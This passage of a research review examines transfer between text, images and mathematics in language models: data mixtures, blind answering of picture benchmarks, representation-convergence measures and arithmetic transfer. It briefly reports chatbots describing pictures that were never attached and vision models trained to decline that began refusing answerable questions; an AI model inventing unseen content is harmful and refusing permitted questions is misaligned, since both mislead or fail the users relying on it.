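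In another test, the models had to explain their answers, and a second language model judged the explanations. As the share of code reasoning in the training text rose from zero to 100 percent, the share of explanations judged sound rose from 4.5 to 9.5 percent, and the average explanation grew from 8 to 53 words. The improvement may be real, but about nine in ten explanations were still judged unsound, and models trained on code may simply write longer explanations.

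Finally, the team trained two 7-billion-weight models on a trillion tokens each, one on the language-favouring mixture and one on the compromise mixture.

| | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-favouring mixture | 46.9 | 28.4 | 21.5 | 46.3 | 37.3 |
| Compromise mixture | 49.6 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 46.6 | 38.6 |

The compromise model scored higher in every question group, which supports the practical advice, but the sizes of the gains fit the theory less well. According to the theory, the extra code and mathematics should have helped most with knowledge and vision-centric questions, yet those gained only 0.7 and 0.3 points, while the two perception groups gained 2.7 and 2.1. The compromise model was also the better language model, with a perplexity of 7.5 against 8.7, so a general improvement may explain the result just as well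 as a special link between reasoning and vision.

### Adding text to a fixed amount of picture data

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a second paper from Meta and Oxford, studies models that learn from text and pictures together from the start. The models have 2.3 billion weights, with shared attention layers for text and pictures and separate feedforward layers for each. They learn to describe and generate pictures, then all get the same fine-tuning on questions about pictures before the tests.

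In the main experiment, the researchers kept image data at 50 billion tokens and increased text from zero to 200 billion. Scores improved steadily in all four groups of image questions, and so did the quality of generated images. The pattern was the same when they removed the encoder and fed in raw pixels.

Total training also rose, from 50 billion tokens to 250 billion, so the gain might come from more training of any kind. Two other results make this less likely. Adding as many as 200 billion tokens of picture-generation data in the same way did not help models answer questions about pictures. In a separate search, the researchers varied the mixture while holding the total at a trillion tokens. The table's first three columns give percentages of the training data.

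| Text | Describing pictures | Generating pictures | Picture questions | Language tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 | 32.7 | 41.9 |
| 30 | 35 | 35 | 35.0 | 45.0 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 37.0 | 46.6 |
| 70 | 15 | 15 | 38.1 | 47.0 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 35.8 | 48.1 |
| 70 | 25 | 5 | 38.5 | 46.9 |

Raising the share of text from 10 to 70 percent cut the picture data by two thirds, yet accuracy on picture questions rose by 5.4 points. Neighbouring mixtures sometimes differed by a point or more in no clear order, but a rise of that size is unlikely to be noise. In a larger comparison, with 13.5 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, moving 20 percent of the data from picture generation to text also raised the average score on picture questions, from 41.4 to 43.1.

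Transfer in the other direction, from images to language, was weaker. Adding image-description data slightly lowered language scores, which the researchers attribute mostly to captions being unlike ordinary text. Adding image-generation data had little effect on them.

Some of the benefit of training on text may not depend on the text's meaning. In runs with equal amounts of text and pictures, the researchers replaced web pages with "words" made of one repeated letter. This reduced error in generating pictures more than real text did. Training on plain coloured backgrounds made a model slightly better at language, while training on photographs made it slightly worse. The researchers think that any second task brings some benefit, but that a difficult one also competes for the network's capacity. When text and pictures no longer shared attention layers, the benefit shrank to about a fifth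 of its original size for language and somewhat under two fifths for generating pictures. These results resemble the gains from brackets and cellular automata, but the repeated letters helped with generating pictures and would probably be poor preparation for answering questions about them.

### Learning a concept in one task and using it in another

It is hard to tell from real data which concepts transfer, because nearly every concept appears throughout it. The researchers therefore rendered about a million scenes of simple objects and removed one concept at a time from one of the model's two tasks, understanding pictures or generating them. For example, a model might answer questions about yellow objects but never have to generate one. This tests transfer between the two tasks, not transfer from text.

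Colours and shapes did not transfer in either direction. A model that could identify yellow objects was no better at generating them than a model that had never been trained on yellow objects. Size, number and spatial relations partly transferred from understanding to generating, but hardly at all from generating to understanding, apart from a small effect for number.

A model could still retain knowledge that it couldn't use immediately. When the researchers briefly trained the models on the missing colour or shape, those that had already generated it learned to answer questions about it faster, with average accuracy 13 to 27 points higher over this period. Practice in understanding did not help models learn to generate colours faster, and it helped only slightly with shapes.

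These results make the failures of the text-only models in 2024 less surprising. A network can learn the color yellow for one task and be unable to use it in another, much as GPT-4 could write code that draws a bicycle but fail to recognize one in someone else's code.

### Adding pictures late

Most developers train a language model first and add vision afterwards. The researchers trained models on text alone for up to 800 billion tokens before introducing pictures. The longer they waited, the worse the models did on most visual tests, an effect they call "vision laziness".

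Much of this decline may have occurred because models that started on pictures later trained on fewer of them. Every model trained on a trillion tokens in total, and pictures made up half of the tokens after the text-only stage. A model that started on pictures immediately trained on 500 billion tokens of them, while one that started after 800 billion tokens of text trained on 100 billion. In the larger 13.5-billion-weight models, where the researchers kept the amount of picture data equal, introducing it late lowered the average score on picture questions only from 41.4 to 40.7.

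Measurements inside the networks further support the idea. Every model received the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after its text-only stage. In models with a longer text-only stage, the feedforward layers for pictures produced weaker signals, and there was less attention from words to the picture. The drop in attention is more convincing evidence, because weak signals can still matter. The researchers suggest that a model already good at language can predict an answer from the words more easily than it can learn to use the picture.

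### Questions that need no picture

If models can answer picture questions from the words alone, many of the scores in this field need rechecking. *Learning to See Before Seeing*, for example, added a blind stage before the normal training of its two 7-billion-weight models, training them to answer picture questions without the pictures. This raised the average score of both models by 0.9 points, about two thirds of the gain from the better text mixture.

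Scores rose most on knowledge questions, by 2.0 and 2.2 points, and fell on questions about text and charts, by 0.7 and 1.0. This pattern would be expected if the models had learned to rely on the question rather than the image, since reading a chart requires seeing it. The team points this out and advises against using the method as standard practice. The pattern also casts doubt on part of their main finding, because a model that has read more science and mathematics may do better on science questions with pictures by needing the pictures less. Testing each model with and without the pictures would show how much of the gain came from using them.

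The team also asked a range of chatbots two questions about pictures without attaching any. Several said they couldn't see a picture, but most chose an answer, and Claude Opus 4.1 described a street with buildings and trees.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, measured this on a larger scale. They gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six well-known benchmarks without the pictures or videos. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy. They did worse when told the picture was missing and asked to guess. Asking a model to guess is the usual way to find questions that need no picture, so this check probably misses many of them.

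The 70 to 80 percent figure includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0 percent with pictures and 47.9 percent without, so it kept 63 percent of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having four options, so guessing alone would give 25 percent. GPT-5.1 kept about 45 percent of its accuracy above that level.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model, and radiologists by more than 10 percent on average, without seeing an X-ray. It had trained on over half a million questions in the same style. The result is strong evidence against the benchmark as a test of reading X-rays, but it does not show that the other models ignored the images.

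For a fairer comparison, they removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its picture. This left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks.

| | MMMU-Pro, all | MMMU-Pro, remaining | MicroVQA, all | MicroVQA, remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 67.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 72.8 | 68.8 | 23.2 |

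The filter is stricter than it looks, because three models guessing independently among four options would remove 58 percent of the questions even from a benchmark with no hints. It also tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Still, the models answered about 70 percent of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly, which they could hardly have done without using the pictures. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, they did no better than chance. How much a model uses the pictures evidently depends on the subject, so a good score in one field doesn't guarantee a good score in another.

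Even comparing a model's answers with and without a picture cannot show whether the model used the picture for a particular answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses such comparisons to label answers as ungrounded, but treats the label only as a proxy for this reason. Training can reduce ungrounded answers. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes models trained to refuse questions about blank or mismatched pictures. The models stopped answering questions about blank pictures, but they still sometimes answered when given a wrong picture of the right kind, and they began refusing some questions they could have answered.

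### Failures of basic perception

Current models do much worse on tests that leave little room for guessing. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 problems that require repeated looking, such as counting regions or connected shapes. In July 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6 percent of them, and Claude Fable 5, which is excellent at coding, solved 3.5 percent. Three people averaged 96.1 percent. The test is small, and newer models may do better, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by the choice of problems.

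*BabyVision* (2026), a set of tests based on children's abilities, reports that models with strong results on PhD-level questions struggle with visual tasks that young children find easy, such as choosing the piece that completes a shape. *KidVis* (2026), another such set, reports that larger models are not reliably better at these kinds of tasks. One would expect size to help more if reasoning learned from text could make up for poor perception.

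*BabyVision* suggests that models turn shapes into something like words and lose detail in doing so. A person can compare two curves directly, but a model that has reduced both to "a curved edge" can no longer tell them apart. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) gives a similar account, in which models do worse at matching shapes or regions they cannot name. Teaching them made-up names for the shapes helped.

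When a model answers a question about an image wrongly, the encoder may not have recorded the relevant detail, or the language model may not have used it. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) distinguish these cases by training simple classifiers on the outputs of the encoder, the projector and the language model, then comparing the results with the full system's answers. If a classifier can get the right answer from the encoder's output but the full system answers wrongly, the information was lost after the encoder.

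According to *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in 2025 that answers read directly from the vision encoder were better than the full model's on vision-centric tasks, and they blamed the language model's use of the visual information. But language models can also make up for a weak encoder. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports that when attention inside the encoder was blocked, so that its output lacked context, the language model could supply some of what was missing.

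A text-trained model can improve on what the encoder gives it, but it can also discard useful information, so it is too simple to assign perception to the encoder and reasoning to the language model. This loss of information comes at least partly from training, since *VLMs Need Words* reports that fine-tuning models directly on visual comparison improved their performance without the same reliance on names.

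## Whether text and image models form similar internal representations

Merullo and colleagues connected an image encoder to a language model with a single matrix, which suggests that the two networks already organised their vectors in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesise that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow and train on more data and more tasks, even if one network learns from text and the other from pictures. They reason that texts and pictures both reflect the same world, so large models would recover the same structure from either. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only from shadows on the wall.

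If text and image models form similar internal representations, a text-trained network would already contain much of the structure that an image network has to learn. Text training could then help with images by providing that structure, in addition to the general operations that a network can also learn from bracket strings.

### The argument and its conditions

Huh and colleagues describe three pressures towards a common representation. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Training also favours simple solutions, so two large networks are less likely to learn needlessly different ones.

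They add a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Suppose the world is a series of separate events, and a network learns to distinguish pairs of events that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the best such network gives events *a* and *b* vectors with the product

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c

Here *P(a, b)* is the probability that the two events occur close together, *P(a)* and *P(b)* are their separate probabilities, and *c* is a constant. Events that occur together four times as often as they would by chance have a product of log 4 + c, or about 1.39 + c.

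Suppose one network receives a picture of each event and another receives a phrase for it. If every event has one picture and one phrase, and no two events share either, then any two pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching phrases do. Both networks therefore learn the same products, and so the same similarities between events.

Real data does not meet the one-to-one condition. Huh and colleagues concede that words cannot convey everything about watching a solar eclipse, and that no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". In such cases, they expect the information shared by the two inputs to limit how closely the representations agree. The proof also concerns networks that learn by comparing pairs, while GPT-2 and its successors learn by predicting the next token.

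In one encouraging example from real data, Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in photographs, and again by language models' vectors for colour words. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours.

### Counting shared neighbours

The vectors of two networks cannot be compared number by number, because they differ in length and their axes have no common meaning. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each network places close together, using a measure called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap:

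1. Take *n* captioned pictures. Run the pictures through the image model and the captions through the text model, so that each item has two vectors.
2. For each item, list the *k* other items with the most similar picture vectors and the *k* with the most similar caption vectors.
3. Count the items that are on both lists and divide by *k*.
4. Average the result over all *n* items.

Here is an invented case with five items and k = 2.

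| Item | Nearest by caption | Nearest by picture | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | lemon, apple | basketball, lemon | 1/2 |
| Lemon | orange, apple | tennis ball, orange | 1/2 |
| Apple | orange, lemon | orange, lemon | 2/2 |
| Basketball | tennis ball, orange | orange, tennis ball | 2/2 |
| Tennis ball | basketball, apple | lemon, basketball | 1/2 |

The average is 0.7, only 0.2 above what two unrelated models would score on average. Their expected score is k / (n − 1), which with only five items is 2/4, or 0.5.

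Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and k = 10, so the score expected by chance is about 0.01. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Better models of either kind overlapped more with models of the other kind. The highest score was about 0.16, so the two models shared an average of about 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. This is about 16 times the chance level, but identical representations would share all ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

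### Correcting for chance

Neighbour overlap is a local measure because it compares only each item's short list of nearest neighbours. Global measures use the similarities between all pairs of items. The most common, centred kernel alignment (CKA), builds a table of these similarities for each model, centres both tables and measures how closely they match. It also ranges from 0 to 1.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that model size inflates similarity scores in two ways. When vectors are long and there are few items to compare, even unrelated representations partly match, so wider networks score higher. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the best score that can arise by chance.

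To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeated the whole analysis, including the search over layers. Many such shuffles give a threshold *t* that unrelated data would exceed only 5 percent of the time. The corrected score is

(observed − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if the observed score is below *t*. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the quality of the language model, and afterwards 0.45. For neighbour overlap the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models come to agree on which items are neighbours but not on the overall layout, or even on the distances between neighbours. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic version, since models with the same overall layout would also have the same neighbours.

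In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) identify a weakness in the correction: its threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that actually match best. The correction removed or reversed CKA's rise with model size in three of four families of language models, and in those three the chance level had grown at least as fast as the score. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the CKA trend kept its direction after correction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

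A less noticed result in their paper, and a more worrying one for both sides, concerns Huh and colleagues' decision to clip extreme values in the vectors before comparing them. In the BLOOMZ family, the rank correlation between model size and neighbour overlap at the middle layers was 0.84 with clipping and −0.92 without it. For CKA, the correlation fell from 0.70 to −1.00 when clipping was removed. If a routine choice in preparing the data can reverse the trend within a model family, then a rise in similarity with model size is weak evidence of convergence.

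Neighbour overlap depends only on which items are related, while CKA also depends on how strongly they are related. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, suspected that this difference matters, rather than whether a measure is local or global. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances, using the shortest network of links that connects all the items. Overlap between these networks rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly duplicates neighbour overlap.

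You et al. also made their test stricter by giving less weight to a shared neighbour if the two models placed it at different distances. At one setting, a 10 percent difference in distance reduces the weight to 0.39, and the average score also fell to 39 percent of its original value. The distances evidently differ by roughly a tenth or more, a modest disagreement. But larger models' tendency to agree more also weakened as the test became stricter, which is harder to reconcile with convergence on a single representation.

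### Larger collections of pictures

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car may have just a few other vehicles to match, and two models will both choose them because nothing is closer. In a collection of millions, an image model may choose a car photographed from the same angle, while a text model chooses a caption about the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and tests whether the overlap between the models' choices survives in larger collections.

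They took the original 1,024 items and searched for their nearest neighbours among up to 15 million captioned pictures. The overlap between a text model's neighbours and an image model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when comparing the 10 nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 when comparing only the nearest. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates the team had failed to remove. Pairs of models of the same type, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections.

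Shi and colleagues reply that part of this fall comes from the measure. Ten neighbours are about 1 percent of a collection of 1,024 but less than a millionth of 15 million, so the test looks for much finer similarities as the collection grows. When they increased the collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the typical overlap between text and image models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, the overlap stays roughly constant, as Koepke and colleagues had also found.

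Koepke and colleagues had anticipated the point about chance. Identical representations would agree at every scale, so a score far above chance but near zero means only that the models partly agree. Shi and colleagues' own results for other pairs of models support them. Overlap fell much less between two image models than between text and image models, and hardly at all between copies of one language model trained from different random starts, so a finer test alone cannot explain the fall between text and image models. The two teams' measurements are compatible, and both suggest that text and image models agree on broad groupings much more than on close distinctions.

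Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued. They tested 55 language models and compared the stronger, newer ones with the line fitted to the models of 2024. The newer models scored higher on tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, but did not overlap more with image models. The old line predicted their overlap less accurately than their average overlap did. The trend partly continued when the team measured language ability by text prediction or by a test of everyday common sense. They held the image models fixed, so the result does not rule out further convergence if both kinds of model improve together.

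### How much the captions leave out

A low score may also reflect poor captions. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions raised agreement, as expected if missing information were part of the problem. Koepke and colleagues tested this with captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement rose but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two image models.

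To locate the disagreement, Koepke and colleagues ranked all pairs of pictures by similarity in each model and correlated the rankings. Text and image models reached 51 to 58 percent of the agreement found between image models, and 77 to 85 percent among pictures of the same class. When the team averaged each class into one point, the correlation between text and image models was 0.79, at most 84 percent of the correlation between image models, which was at least 0.94. The team interprets its results as showing that text and image models share coarse structure but differ in fine structure. But by these figures, their agreement falls short of that between image models by about as much between classes as within them, so the evidence for that interpretation comes mainly from the neighbour test.

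Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats each caption as a noisy measurement. Five people who describe one photograph will mention different things, and a language model gives their captions different vectors. If the noise in captions is unrelated to the noise in pictures, then

observed CKA = corrected CKA × reliability of pictures × reliability of captions

Reliability, which can be estimated from several captions of the same scene, is 1 when every caption gives the same vector and lower when the vectors vary. For one language model with 6.9 billion weights, the reliability of a single caption of a video clip was 0.35, so the choice of caption alone cut the measured alignment by about two thirds.

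The correction raised the scores of eleven language models on a set of 3,200 photographs from between 0.27 and 0.52 to between 0.64 and 0.67. After it, three large language models, including one from a weaker family outside those eleven, averaged only 0.058 below the best match between the image model and an image model of another family. The correction can also change rankings. On video clips, a sentence encoder with 22 million weights beat all three 7-billion-weight models when Kutlu used single captions, but fell behind two of them after the correction. Its advantage had come from treating different captions of a clip more consistently.

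These corrected values are estimates. On the video clips, Kutlu used two captions per clip to predict the score obtained by averaging 18 captions, with a typical error of 0.004. The same kind of test on photographs did not reach the precision he had set in advance. The correction also applies only to CKA, which mainly reflects broad structure, so it does not explain the low neighbour overlap in large collections.

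*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the representations converge to. "Overwhelming" seems too strong for text and images. The two types of model clearly resemble each other more than chance would explain, but whether they are still becoming more alike depends on the measure, layers and models chosen.

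### Neurons that link pictures to words

Another approach is to look inside a single network for neurons (the individual units of its feedforward layers) that respond to the same concept in pictures and in words. Schwettmann and colleagues did this in 2023. According to *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), they used a single linear layer to connect an image encoder trained without labels to a frozen, text-only transformer, and the combined system then captioned images.

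Schwettmann and colleagues found that pictures were translated into words in deeper layers of the language model, rather than simply at the start by the projector. What they called multimodal neurons did the translation. Each responded consistently to a particular visual concept and made related words more likely. Switching these neurons off changes the model's captions. This causal effect is stronger evidence than a correlation, because a neuron can respond to horses without contributing to the word "horse".

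Since the language model was frozen, its neurons must have acquired their links to words from text. But the projector was trained on captioned pictures, so it may only have learned to activate neurons that already promoted the word "horse", whether or not those neurons encoded anything about what horses look like.

*Learning to See Before Seeing* cites these neurons as responding to the same abstract concept in text and in pictures, and counts them as support for the Platonic hypothesis. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) describes them more narrowly, as explaining how a language model converts visual representations into text. The causal effect on captions supports the narrower description. To establish a shared concept, one would also want to know whether switching off the "horse" neurons makes the model worse at answering written questions about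 horses, even when the answer does not contain the word.

### From similar geometry to transfer

Similar representations could make transfer easier. If a text model already places cats near dogs and far from lorries, a simple map might be enough to fit images into the same arrangement. Huh and colleagues draw this conclusion and also predict that training on images should help language models and that training on text should help image models. Some results fit this prediction, such as the gains from added text in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*.

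However, the similarity measures do not test whether transfer happens. They compare only the vectors of finished models, usually ones that have never trained on each other's data. They do not show whether a layer that processes one model's vectors could do anything useful with the other's. For example, rotating all of a model's vectors leaves every neighbour list unchanged, but the next layer could not use the rotated vectors without further training.

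Transfer can also occur without similar concepts. Pretraining on strings of brackets, which describe nothing visible, helped networks learn to classify photographs. In the frozen GPT-2 experiment, the network received small patches of pixels, so any similarity in how text and image models arrange the concepts of cat and dog would have been of little use until the network had identified what the patches showed.

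A direct test would train text models of equal size and language ability on the same pictures and check whether those that match image models more closely learn faster. The comparison would prove little if the models differed in language ability. Huh and colleagues found that language models that match image models more closely also do better at common-sense questions and school mathematics, but such a correlation can arise without any transfer.

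## Mathematics: what it gains from text and what it gives to other subjects

Researchers have used controlled experiments to test directly whether skill transfers to and from mathematics. Some compared text-trained models with untrained ones on arithmetic. Others trained models further on mathematics and then tested them on coding, science or conversation.

The domains of text and arithmetic overlap. Web text contains many prices, scores and worked sums, so a model that learns arithmetic quickly after training on it may simply have begun learning arithmetic during that training.

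### From text to arithmetic

Early papers reported that text-trained models needed far fewer examples to learn mathematical tasks. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) found that the text-trained model T5 learned addition from about a tenth as many examples as a network trained from scratch. Pretraining also helped with sums in rarely used number bases, so T5 was probably not just recalling sums from the web. *Pretrained Language Models are Symbolic Mathematics Solvers too!* (2021) describes a model that had first learned to translate English into Romanian. After 1 million training examples, it was about as good at symbolic integration as an earlier system that had used 40 to 80 million. But the two systems were different networks, so pretraining may not be the only reason the newer one needed fewer examples.

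The way numbers are written can matter just as much. With 1,000 training examples, T5 could barely add two-digit numbers in ordinary notation. When Nogueira and colleagues put a power of ten after each digit, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", the model added 15-digit numbers almost perfectly. With enough data, every notation they tried reached at least 97 percent accuracy. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reports that showing the intermediate steps of a sum also speeds up learning, even in networks never trained on language. A network trained from scratch can therefore look weak at arithmetic because of its input format.

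In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) traced the benefit of text to one part of the network. They trained versions of GPT-2 to add numbers up to 260, in questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". Each number was a single token, so the networks could not add digit by digit.

| Network | Starting weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
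| GPT-2-XL, 48 layers | Text-trained | 99.7 |
| GPT-2-XL, 48 layers | Random | 94.4 |
| GPT-2-small, 12 layers | Random | 54.0 |
| GPT-2-small, 12 layers | Random, with frozen text-trained token vectors | 100 |

In the last row, every attention and feedforward layer started from random weights, so the whole benefit came from the token vectors. The frozen GPT-2 experiment of 2021 bypassed those vectors.

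The text-trained vectors contain components that rise and fall at regular intervals as the numbers increase, with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and one with period 10 tracks the last digit. Slower waves indicate the rough size of a number. A simplified version of how the model finds 15 + 93 = 108 gives each candidate answer *n* the score

score(n) = Σ_T cos(2π(n − 108) / T)

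with one wave for each period *T*.

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 520 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 107 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 108 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 118 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 3.99 |

The short waves rule out 106 and 107, but only the long one separates 108 from 118. (In the real model the waves differ in height.) Many wrong answers should therefore be off by a multiple of ten, and Zhou and colleagues found that this was true of 93 percent of GPT-J's errors and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. The GPT-2-XL trained from scratch had no short waves and was often off by one. Removing the short waves from the output of the text-trained model's attention layers lowered accuracy to 78 percent, and removing the long ones from its feedforward layers lowered it to 36 percent.

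Learning addition does not require text, though. In Zhong and Andreas's experiments, two-layer networks with no pretraining learned ten-digit addition perfectly. Text specifically helped GPT-2-small learn how several hundred separate tokens relate to one another.

Later work casts some doubt on what the waves mean. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports them in transformers, other kinds of language model and classical word embeddings, an older method that produces only word vectors, and attributes them to shared training data and tokenization. Removing either the links between numbers and nearby words or the links between one number and another left the waves in place, but made it harder for probes to recover the numbers' structure from the vectors. The presence of waves is therefore weak evidence that a model can calculate with them. The usable structure seems to come from the way people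 write about numbers, which is already quite close to arithmetic.

### Text without sums

A cleaner test is to remove the mathematics from the training text. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) converted most numerals in a large web collection into words and discarded every document that still contained symbols such as "+" or "=". They trained a model the size of GPT-2 on the remaining 45 percent of the documents. The text still contained ordinary dates and times, as well as number words such as "one hundred".

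They then trained this model, and an identical one with random weights, on 10,000 short sums such as 4+9−8+8=13. No sum had zero as a term or as its answer, although the digit 0 could appear at the end of an answer such as 10. They tested on sums that did involve zero, such as 2+6+0=8.

Neither GPT-2-sized model could do sums with zero without examples of them, and neither could two language models with a billion weights. All these models are tiny by current standards, so their failure is weak evidence about today's best systems. Both GPT-2-sized models improved quickly when the training data included some sums with zero. The text-trained one passed 60 percent accuracy with 64 examples and 90 percent with 1,024. On average, it needed 48.5 percent fewer examples than the untrained one to reach the same accuracy, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 41 to 56 percent.

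Zeng and colleagues also left out each of the other digits in turn. The text-trained model did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range and worst when it was 0 or 9. They suspect the model could fill a gap between familiar digits but not extend the sequence beyond them.

The result is good evidence that pretraining on text helps with arithmetic even when the text contains almost no sums, but the reason is unclear. The model may have connected the new symbols with number words, or it may have learned general operations that networks can also learn from strings of brackets. The study has no control model pretrained on meaningless data, which would separate these explanations. It also used the same learning rate for both GPT-2-sized models, which may have suited the text-trained one better.

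Halving the data is a modest benefit compared with T5's tenfold saving. Much of T5's advantage may have come from numbers in its training text, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

### An audit of models trained on mathematics

Skill could also transfer from mathematics to other subjects. Adding mathematical text to pretraining has helped language models reason about pictures. Many developers also use mathematics to train general reasoning, partly because a program can check the answers.

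In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 published models that had received extra training in reasoning. They compared each model with the one it started from on three groups of tests: mathematics, other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medical exams) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Their Transferability Index is based on relative gains:

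relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

Suppose a model's mathematics score rises from 40 to 60 and its coding score from 50 to 55. The relative gains are 50 and 10 percent, so the index for coding is 20. A negative index means the model improved at mathematics and got worse at the other tests.

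Huan and colleagues' table shows how gains in mathematics transferred to other domains for 15 models. On other reasoning tests, the transfer index is positive for 14 of them. On tasks that need little reasoning, all nine models trained by SFT (imitating worked solutions) got worse, while five of the six trained by RL (rewards for correct answers) improved. The paper's conclusion that most models fail to transfer their gains therefore fits only the tasks that need little reasoning.

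Even this contrast is hard to interpret, because the two groups had different starting points. All six RL models started from base models, which have only been pretrained and often answer in the wrong form. Seven of the nine SFT models started from models already trained to follow instructions. A base model can improve easily on such tasks, whereas an instruction-trained model can lose skills it already has.

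### The same problems, taught in two ways

Huan and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment with one base model, Qwen3-14B, and about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy by SFT on correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model, and another by RL on its own attempts. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
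| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 (mixed mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
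| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

After RL on mathematics alone, the model scored higher on every test, gaining 15 points in science and 11 in coding. SFT raised the science score almost as much, but it lowered the coding score by 8 points and sharply lowered scores on the last four tests.

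The summary figures are less reliable than the individual scores. The paper reports an average of 60.0 for RL on the four other reasoning tests, but those scores average 51.0. Recalculating the index from the table also gives results that differ from the paper's.

| Index | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning, as printed | 68.6 | 79.6 |
| Other reasoning, recalculated | 85.7 | 83.9 |
| Other reasoning, without ACPBench | −0.5 | 15.0 |
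| Little reasoning, as printed and recalculated | −41.2 | 29.3 |
| Little reasoning, without CoQA | −37.4 | 4.6 |

The printed 68.6 for SFT matches its ACPBench score, so it may be a copying error. With the recalculated figures, SFT is slightly ahead of RL on other reasoning, the opposite of the paper's message. But both high values depend on ACPBench, where the starting score was so low that a rise of 55 points counts as a relative gain of 511 percent. Without that test, the index for RL falls from 84 to 15.

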